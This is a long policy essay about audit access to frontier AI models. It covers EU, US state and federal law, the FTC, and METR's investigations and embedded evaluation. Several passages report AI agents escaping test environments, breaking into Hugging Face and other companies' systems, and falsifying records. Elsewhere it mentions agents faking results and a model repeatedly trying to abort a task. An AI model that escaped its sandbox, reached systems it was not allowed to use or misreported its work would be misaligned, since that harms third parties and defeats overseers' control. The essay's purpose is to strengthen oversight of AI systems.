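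Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigations as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation" and says experts have not agreed on what the AI Office is allowed to do about a model before its release. The Commission told Soares that the duties on an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

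The Commission has a stronger case with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face. Sol was already on sale at the time, so OpenAI can't easily describe it as a model that had yet to reach the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model. If the exemption for models not yet on the market covers it, the AI Office can question OpenAI about its risk assessment for Sol but may have no right to examine the model that did most of the damage.

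Article 2(8) also contains an exception: "testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion". The agents reached real companies' systems, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An accidental escape from a test that should have been sealed doesn't obviously fit that definition.

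The Commission already treats some test incidents as reportable. Soares writes that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about its models escaping a test environment in May and interacting with RubyGems, a public library of software. The courts have not yet decided whether the Commission's reading of the Act is right.

The AI Office's strongest sanctions include restricting or recalling a model on the EU market, but a recall achieves nothing against a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a developer can say it has shut down the offending model and now uses another.

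### The Code of Practice

Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The Code requires "appropriate" access for internal and external evaluation teams but does not define "appropriate", which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their Access Levels.

The Code is more specific about models already on the market. Signatories promise to give enough independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators through legal or technical means.

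A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also do without them before release if it has searched early and properly and found nobody qualified. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has been developing standards for evaluators' qualifications and independence. Until it settles them, developers have considerable freedom to decide who counts as qualified.

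If a developer refuses to give an outside evaluator access, the evaluator can't sue for it under the Code. Only the AI Office can act, by asking the developer to show that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way.

### What the ministry could demand

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to give companies and public bodies that build on their models enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The ministry built its assistant on such a model, so it could ask for this documentation and complain to the AI Office if the developer withheld it. The required list includes the model's release date, design, permitted uses and training data, but not other customers' complaints or how often the model invents court rulings.

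The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", and the provider and the organisation using it must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. National authorities can ask for these logs.

The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and deciding who receives essential public benefits. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. A farm subsidy may not count as an essential benefit, and an assistant that only drafts letters may not count as assessing anyone's eligibility. The ministry would therefore be unwise to rely on this law to preserve its logs.

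### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to giving independent researchers a legal right of access. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the matter, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. The regulator then orders the platform to provide the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the researchers must publish the results free of charge. If an order would expose trade secrets or weaken the platform's security, the platform can ask the regulator to change it, and the regulator decides whether to do so.

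Article 40 applies only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. Grok is the clearest example of a chatbot it covers, because Grok is built into X, a designated platform. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, but in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. Without a designation, researchers have no right to ChatGPT's data under Article 40.

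Even with one, they would get data about the service, such as how it selects sources. Article 40 provides no clear right to weights or activations. The Commission has enforced the article's separate rule on public data, which doesn't require researchers to be vetted. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

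### Reporting duties in California and New York

The United States has no federal law that gives an auditor access to a frontier model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use. They must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they don't have to use any. The law gives no auditor or state official a right to test a model or read its logs. It does protect certain employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may reveal information that the company would rather keep private.

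Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. One category of incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The agents that broke into Hugging Face and other companies' systems in 2026 injured nobody, so the break-ins were not in that category. They were also far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

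Another category covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The argument that the OpenAI case belongs in this category is weak. Some agents falsified records, but METR found that the agents very rarely thought about hiding from humans. A reporting duty triggered by an injury does not cover earlier incidents that could warn of one.

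New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to the 2026 incidents. It largely follows California's approach but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It doesn't require an independent audit either. In both states, developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

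| US instrument | Who gets access, and to what | Trigger | Secrecy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's emergency office: incident reports and risk summaries | A qualifying incident, or a regular deadline | The state's public-records law doesn't apply to the reports | In force; the 2026 break-ins didn't qualify |
| RAISE Act | New York's new office: incident reports and company disclosures | A qualifying incident, or a filing deadline | Developers may redact what they publish | Begins in January 2027 |
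| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and licensed verifiers: records, staff and systems | Annual audits and continuing assessments | Redacted public reports | A bill |
| White House framework | The government: models before wide release | The developer volunteers | The government has kept the terms private | Shown to selected companies in August 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission | The agency: documents and testimony | Suspected unfair or deceptive practices | Mostly confidential | In use against Anthropic and OpenAI |

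### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would create the right of access that the state laws lack. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would get "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, its revenue exceeded $50 million and it spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

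The auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass. The bill therefore adds a stricter regime for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would also have to hire a verifier, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

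The verifier would have stronger rights than the annual auditor. A developer could make the auditor work on its premises and forbid it to take notes or make copies. Restrictions on the verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. It would send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it.

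The public would get a redacted version within 30 days, with a reason for each redaction. If an official considered a redaction to a verifier's report too broad, the Commerce Department would have to review it. The unredacted assessment would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The bill is less clear about the annual audit. One clause gives the department a redacted report, while another requires an unredacted copy of any publication that a developer has redacted.

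The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control of such model", even if no one is hurt. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under this definition, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

Under the bill, the maximum civil penalty for refusing access would be $1 million per violation per day. A company with annual sales of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion under the EU's 3% rule, and would take more than three years to owe as much for a single violation under the bill. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which may matter more to such a company than the penalty.

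The bill covers only catastrophic risk, so an audit under it wouldn't look for the ministry's invented rulings. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this clause targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

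The bill has sponsors from both parties but has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only its introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as of mid-September, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Even if Congress passed the bill, the first annual audits wouldn't be due for another year.

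### Voluntary review by the White House

The Trump administration has created a voluntary framework under which the government can review powerful models before wide release. In August 2026 it showed the terms to selected companies and said it would not publish them, according to Semafor. Companies that were not briefed might not volunteer, because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to.

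Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for the framework's release. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and learn the legal authority behind it. Until the administration publishes the terms, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers see only a model's answers or also its internals, or what happens if reviewers object to the model's release. The right to refuse may also be weaker than it appears, because the same government awards defence contracts and controls exports.

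### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The clearest American use of compulsory power against AI companies comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency. It needs no special AI law, because it can investigate "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" on its own initiative. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

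The FTC can demand information without waiting for an injury or a catastrophe. If the developer of the ministry's model had advertised to American customers that its latest version invents half as many court rulings, the agency could demand the test results behind that claim and question the people who ran the tests. A company can still delay access by refusing, because it can contest the demand and the FTC must go to court to enforce it.

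The FTC's power to investigate depends on a link to consumer protection, so it would find it harder to investigate a dangerous ability if the developer had never misdescribed that ability or sold the model. The FTC must also keep most of what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so other auditors may learn nothing from the documents it obtains.

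## Who should hold audit access and who decides what is published

Every candidate for audit access is limited in what it can see or publish, and some of these limits are more damaging than others. The FTC can compel a company to hand over its test results, but it must keep most of them confidential. METR has seen only what developers agreed to show it, though it can publish its findings.

### Five criteria for choosing an auditor

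Five properties matter most in an auditor:

- Independence: the auditor can embarrass the developer without losing pay, shares or future work.
- Competence: the auditor can find faults in current models and recognise misleading evidence.
- Security: the auditor can protect weights, trade secrets and users' messages from thieves.
- Freedom to publish: the auditor, not the developer, decides what the public reads.
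- Breadth of questions: the auditor can follow the evidence beyond the questions agreed at the start.

The ratings in this table are rough judgments based on recent cases.

| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Security | Freedom to publish | Breadth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own audit staff | Low | High | High | Low | High, if managers allow it |
| Embedded evaluators | Low to medium, depending on who pays | High | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
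| Non-profit evaluators working from outside | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| Government institutes | High towards developers, low towards their own government | Medium to high | High | Medium | Medium, or high with legal powers |
| Unaffiliated researchers | High | Varies widely | Low | High, unless they fear reprisals | High, but only for faults that show in the output |

Government institutes are harder to rate than the table suggests. The UK's AI Security Institute published a detailed investigation of Mythos 5's attack on a software project and disagrees with Anthropic about why newer models behave better. No developer could easily have pressured the institute into silence. But the attack took place in a test the institute had set up, so it was partly investigating its own work.

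### The developer's own audit staff

An internal audit function is a team that checks whether the rest of the company follows its own rules. It normally reports to the board, not to the managers whose work it checks. A safety team that builds filters is therefore not an internal audit function, although the same company employs both.

Internal auditors can work all year and read records that the company would hesitate to show anyone else. Two recent failures at Anthropic show how useful that could be. For seven months the company held a transcript in which Claude had tried eight times to abort a task, and for eleven months its biological filters did not run on contractors' conversations. Anthropic already had access in both cases. An internal auditor who sent a known violation through every filter once a month could have found the filter failure within weeks.

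But internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and often own shares in it, and even when they are candid, their managers decide what to publish. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, for example, has a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

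The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, so it was not false. But a reader would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was fairly sure the factor was below two, when its staff had written that they were not. The staff's work was honest, and the public learned of their doubts because an outsider read it.

### Anthropic and Accenture

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with nearly the same access as its staff, but is employed by another organization. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators permanently and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 18 September Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator.

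Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluation work that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead. Faculty's evaluators will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. They will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk to staff. They can also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

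Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it would prefer a pooled fund or government funding, neither of which exists yet. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that many details are still open. Until someone settles them, outsiders can't assume that Accenture would publish a finding that Anthropic disliked.

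The main objection is that Accenture does other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group. About 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Amodei called this Anthropic's largest deployment. The companies also planned products for regulated industries and the public sector, including agents that help citizens deal with government services.

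These ties don't all bias an evaluator in the same direction. Accenture is a customer whose programmers would suffer from Claude's faults, so it has a reason to want them found, but it also sells services built on Claude, which gives it a reason to keep them quiet. Suppose the ministry had bought its drafting assistant from Accenture and the assistant ran on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators discovered that a new version of Claude invented more court rulings and published the finding, their colleagues could lose the contract.

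Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, and it knows how companies and ministries use these models, which many safety researchers do not. It can also hire far more evaluators than a small non-profit. Being paid by the company it audits doesn't disqualify it, because companies pay their accountants too. But since 2002 US law has forbidden accounting firms to sell several kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, so that a larger consulting contract can't influence the audit. Accenture mostly sells Claude to others rather than advice to Anthropic, but the incentive is similar.

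Anthropic has since called for evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). It is hard to argue that Accenture fully meets that standard, given its Claude business. Accenture could be useful as one of several evaluators, but it should not be the only one with deep access.

### METR inside Anthropic

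The October announcement was mainly about METR, which had begun working inside Anthropic as well. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is also an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

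News reports stressed different parts of METR's terms. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic, which could not veto what they published. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

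The two reports are compatible. A developer with a veto can suppress a whole report, while one with a redaction right can only remove passages. The difference is small if the developer may remove any passage and the evaluator may not disclose the removals. The table compares the terms of four pieces of work that METR published in 2026.

| METR's work | What the developer could do to the text | What readers learn about removals |
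|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, May | Veto the whole review | That Anthropic removed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May | Remove or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave the project silently | Removals that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August | Remove non-public information other than the general scope and terms; limit quotations from chains of thought to thirty | Removals that mattered to the conclusions |
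| Second review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, November | Remove any non-public information | Whether Anthropic used this right, and whether findings depended significantly on what it removed |

Over these six months, METR gained more freedom to publish. By November, Anthropic could no longer suppress an entire review, and METR could tell readers when something important was missing. Readers still couldn't see what had been left out, and they had to rely on METR's judgment of what was important.

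### Two agreements about break-ins

METR also made separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to investigate their models' attacks on other organisations. OpenAI gave the investigators six days and limited them to seven agreed questions and a short period ending on 13 July. Anthropic offered much more access in September. Anthropic says its agreement runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Its employees may also share confidential information with METR.

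This difference matters because METR needed a third visit to OpenAI to discover that agents had falsified records. With eight weeks, it could find such problems without depending on another invitation. Access to transcripts from other periods also lets it test whether a break-in was isolated or part of a pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI.

Two weaknesses remain. Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it wants, but both sides must agree to any extension, so Anthropic could refuse one. Employees' permission to share secrets with METR also doesn't allow METR to publish them.

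The eight weeks after the September announcement ended in early November. METR's list of updates, whose newest entry is dated 5 November, includes no report on Anthropic's break-ins, so it is too early to judge the agreement by its results.

METR also had deep access to Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the November review in the table, which drew on the private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

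Deep access is worth having for findings like that one, because a reader of the public report could not have tested the claim. METR published its disagreement about three weeks after Anthropic had given METR's staff desks, which is some evidence that embedding has not silenced it, although METR agreed with Anthropic on the more important question of how dangerous the models were.

### What METR thinks an investigation needs

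On 28 July 2026, the day before its first visit to OpenAI, METR published an account of what a thorough incident investigation requires. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said that companies should record all such incidents and that independent researchers should lead the investigations of the worst ones or at least review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or escaping from test environments.

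An investigation should establish what happened:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards running?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
- Did they try to deceive people, or work together?
- Would they have done something worse in slightly different circumstances?

It should also look for causes, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the behaviour appeared suddenly. It should then assess whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause or only with this example of it.

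To answer these questions, investigators need to be able to do four things:

1. Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.
2. Read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct the incident.
3. Interview staff.
4. Have a language model search the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

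Stronger evidence about causes would come from ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears.

At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and eventually most of the relevant transcripts. It could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so it could not test what those agents would have done under other conditions. METR's agreement with Anthropic appears to give it better access to transcripts and interviews. Anthropic calls the access "wide-ranging", but outsiders can't tell from that whether METR may also run the unreleased research model or search its training data. Without both of those permissions, METR could describe the break-ins in detail but might not learn why they happened.

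METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public the basic facts sooner. That is the best defence of its work at OpenAI, because a report in August on seven questions was more useful to companies running similar agents than a complete one the following spring would have been. But speed justifies a narrow investigation only if somebody later carries out the full one, and OpenAI has no duty to allow that.

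### Whether the need for access softens a report

METR depends on developers' goodwill, and it has described how this affected its Frontier Risk Report on four companies. METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with such companies, and that this had influenced several decisions:

- It let participants leave at any point before they approved the use of their information, without readers finding out.
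- It objected to redactions only if they passed a fairly high bar of importance.
- It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is good editing. But if the editor applies a stricter rule to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, the report will favour the companies even if every sentence in it is true. The option to leave silently could do more harm. If a fifth company had joined, seen that the findings were going badly and left, readers would have seen four participants and a more reassuring picture of the industry.

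METR stands by its conclusions despite these concessions. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only to notify them. METR also wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose. It deserves credit for disclosing the concessions, since no outsider could have discovered them.

Critics of the later investigation at OpenAI mostly objected to its terms: the narrow dates, the fixed list of questions, the missing model and OpenAI's power to remove text. Some argued that nobody should call such work independent, because OpenAI could decline to invite METR back. The criticism is fair as a description of the terms, but it doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong. METR also reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had jointly attacked another company, which was unflattering to OpenAI.

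Gyges (2026) goes further, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. On closeness, Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of these employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

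Money is a smaller threat to an auditor's independence than friendship with developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. The free use in the OpenAI investigation was worth about $400,000. METR could have bought that much computing with less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments it reported in August 2026 for the previous six months. It can't buy access to unreleased models, so developers' control over that access gives them far more influence over METR than free credits do.

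The new funding may also ease the shortage of staff, though not quickly. Six people inside Anthropic can't follow everything the company does, but small teams with good access do find faults. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October it reported that an employee and a colleague from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI. Both tests uncovered new vulnerabilities.

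Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors for asking awkward questions. METR can find Anthropic's errors and publish many of them, as it did in November, but it can't make Anthropic correct them or stop a release.

### Protecting researchers whom nobody invited

Unaffiliated researchers can test a model without the developer's invitation, but they need an account, which the developer can close. Testing a model's safeguards often looks like misuse. A researcher who sends a thousand requests for help with fraud, to see how many the model refuses, breaks most companies' terms of service.

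Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of losing an account or being sued discourages research in the public interest. They consider developers' own programmes for researchers a poor substitute because the company chooses who takes part and has an interest in the results. They propose a legal safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing faults. They also propose a technical safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. A university or another trusted body could vouch for researchers, so that the developer doesn't choose them.

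Software companies have long had established ways to receive reports of security holes, but AI developers often have nothing comparable for other kinds of fault. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs and protect the people who report them, and a shared system that passes each report to every affected company. The shared system matters because a prompt that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on another's.

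Suppose a law professor suspects that the ministry's model invents rulings in many areas of law. With a safe harbour, and without access to any secrets, she could run thousands of test questions, publish the error rate and send the examples to every developer whose model fails in the same way.

A safe harbour for researchers should carry conditions, such as a ban on touching other people's data and a duty to warn the developer before publishing anything dangerous, because criminals would also call themselves researchers. That risk is a weak reason to refuse any protection, since criminals already use the models and don't publish their results. A more serious limitation is that a safe harbour protects the professor while she tests the product but gives her no logs, internal test results or activations.

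### A few deeply trusted auditors

For records of that kind, the argument points towards a small number of auditors. Each additional organisation that holds secrets gives attackers another target. Suppose every organisation with deep access has a 5% chance of a serious leak each year, and leaks occur independently. With *n* such organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

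If each organisation with audit access had an independent 5% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be about 14% with three organisations and 79% with thirty. The 5% is an invented figure, used to illustrate a real risk. METR (2026) treats its two security incidents that year as near misses, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

In-depth evaluation also takes time, as METR's three visits to OpenAI showed, and every new team has to start from the beginning. Staff are likely to speak more openly to evaluators they have known for months than to a different visitor every week. Few people can do the work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

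The same familiarity can make auditors less critical. If only three organisations have deep access, and they share an office building, friends and funders, they may also share blind spots that nobody outside can detect.

Giving more researchers access raises the chance that someone notices a fault, provided the fault is visible to them. If each of 100 groups has a 2% chance of noticing a particular fault, and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if the fault shows only in internal records that the groups can't see, the chance is zero however many groups there are. Many researchers are therefore useful for finding faults that any user might run into, but a few auditors with deeper access are better for finding faults that a developer could conceal.

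### Whether tiers answer both arguments

A tiered scheme would give many people shallow access and a few people deep access. It could have three levels:

1. Anyone with an account may test the product and publish the results, under a safe harbour.
2. Several dozen vetted groups also get raw chains of thought, log-probabilities, switchable filters and summaries of real use.
3. Perhaps three to five organisations get weights, logs, internal documents and staff interviews, under strict security.

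The ministry's problem shows how the levels of access could work together. The law professor finds that invented rulings became more common in March. A vetted group reads the raw chains of thought and finds that they often include a statement that the model has no suitable ruling, followed by an invented one. An embedded auditor checks the version history and finds that the developer had measured the increase before release. Each step needs more access than the one before, and only the embedded auditor sees anything secret.

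Tiered access only works if researchers at the lower levels can get their questions to the deep auditors. If the deep auditors choose their subjects with the developer, they may never learn what those researchers have found. The scheme should therefore let the researchers submit questions, and require the deep auditors to publish an answer to each question they accept and a reason for rejecting each of the others. They can publish an answer such as "the developer knew before release" without revealing a trade secret.

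Someone other than the developer also has to decide who gets greater access. A company that controls this decision can favour polite researchers without openly refusing anyone. In the EU, national regulators already decide which researchers get platform data, and a similar body could do the same for models. It could also distribute the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer, so that no auditor depends on the company it audits for both pay and access.

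With those two conditions, tiered access largely satisfies both arguments. Only a few organisations hold the secrets, and many people can still look for faults and raise questions. Tiered access doesn't solve the problem of an auditor with deep access who is wrong, because researchers with shallow access can't inspect the logs behind the auditor's answer.

### Who audits the auditors

One partial remedy is for auditors to publish their evidence along with their verdict. Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, argues for this in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Nobody can tell from an overall judgment alone whether evaluators investigated well. If they explain what they found and how they analysed it, other scientists can disagree with them, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

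Cotra adds that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. Investigators should instead form their own hypotheses and gather evidence, as scientists do. Publishing details of safety methods would also let rival companies copy them, since companies can't easily share these methods in private. Cotra's point about hypotheses is a good argument for letting auditors choose their own questions, because an auditor who may only check the company's statements will miss whatever the company left out.

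Redactions limit this openness. Cotra believes a careful reader of the OpenAI report can interpret the events about as well as its writers can, but concedes that the team did not publish its code or the prompts it gave its AI analysts. Outsiders also have to trust that evaluators are not lying. A reader can check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence it printed, but not whether the thirty permitted quotations were typical of 1,300 transcripts.

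A body that grants deep access could require candidates to take a yearly test with planted faults, like the game in which a team accused every harmless model. It could plant new faults each time and publish the scores, so that an auditor's reputation would depend less on whom they know. The scores would apply only to faults similar to the planted ones, so a good score should be required for access but not treated as a guarantee that the auditor will find other kinds of fault.

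Only a second team with the same access can properly check the redacted evidence. It could compare fifty of the auditor's claims, chosen at random, with the underlying records and report how many the records support, without repeating the whole audit. Finding no errors in the fifty would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of all the claims are wrong. The second team should come from a different organisation with different funders, and the developer should not choose it.

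The audit team would need supervision too, but each layer of oversight has less to check than the one before. Auditors have to follow a developer's thousands of employees and millions of transcripts, but their supervisor would only have to check a few reports a year. A government agency could do that with a small staff, provided it was not also the customer whose use of the model was being audited.

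Auditors can also let outside researchers test their security. An independent security researcher found the flaw that had exposed METR's unpublished test data in May 2026. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets should offer these researchers the same safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues ask developers to provide.
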